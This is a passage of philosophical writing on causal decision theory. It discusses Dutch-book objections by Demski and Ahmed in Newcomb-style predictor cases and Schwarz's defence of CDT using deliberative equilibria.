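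A causal theorist might also say that the player gives the ticket two prices because she is answering two different questions. Before choosing, she predicts what she will find if she turns out to take one box, and while choosing, she asks what taking one box would cause. In Dawid's terms, she treats herself first as someone who chooses her own treatment and then as someone who has it imposed on her. The bookmaker compares her result only with what she would have had if she had refused both tickets, so it doesn't matter whether she had the same luck as somebody else. But Demski has to assume that she should not change how she values a ticket when she has received no news, and a causal theorist may deny that this applies at the moment of choice.

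In *A dutch book against CDT?*, Schwarz defends CDT against a similar case by Ahmed. Pressing a button costs the agent $1 if the predictor expected her to press it and earns her $1 if not. Afterwards she can bet that the prediction was correct, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it was not. If she presses the button and is confident in the predictor, she will take the bet and lose $0.50 overall, whether or not the prediction was correct.

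Pressing, not pressing and remaining perfectly undecided all appear to be deliberative equilibria. Not pressing is worth $0.50 to an agent who expects not to press, indecision is worth nothing, and pressing is worth −$0.50 to an agent who expects to press. Schwarz's preferred form of CDT selects the best equilibrium, so an agent who follows it doesn't press and avoids the loss. However, these values assume different predictions, so in ranking them Schwarz compares an agent whom the predictor expected to press with one whom it expected not to. Causal theorists reject this kind of comparison in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz makes it only among options that pass a causal test, which one-boxing fails, so his theory can still recommend taking both boxes.
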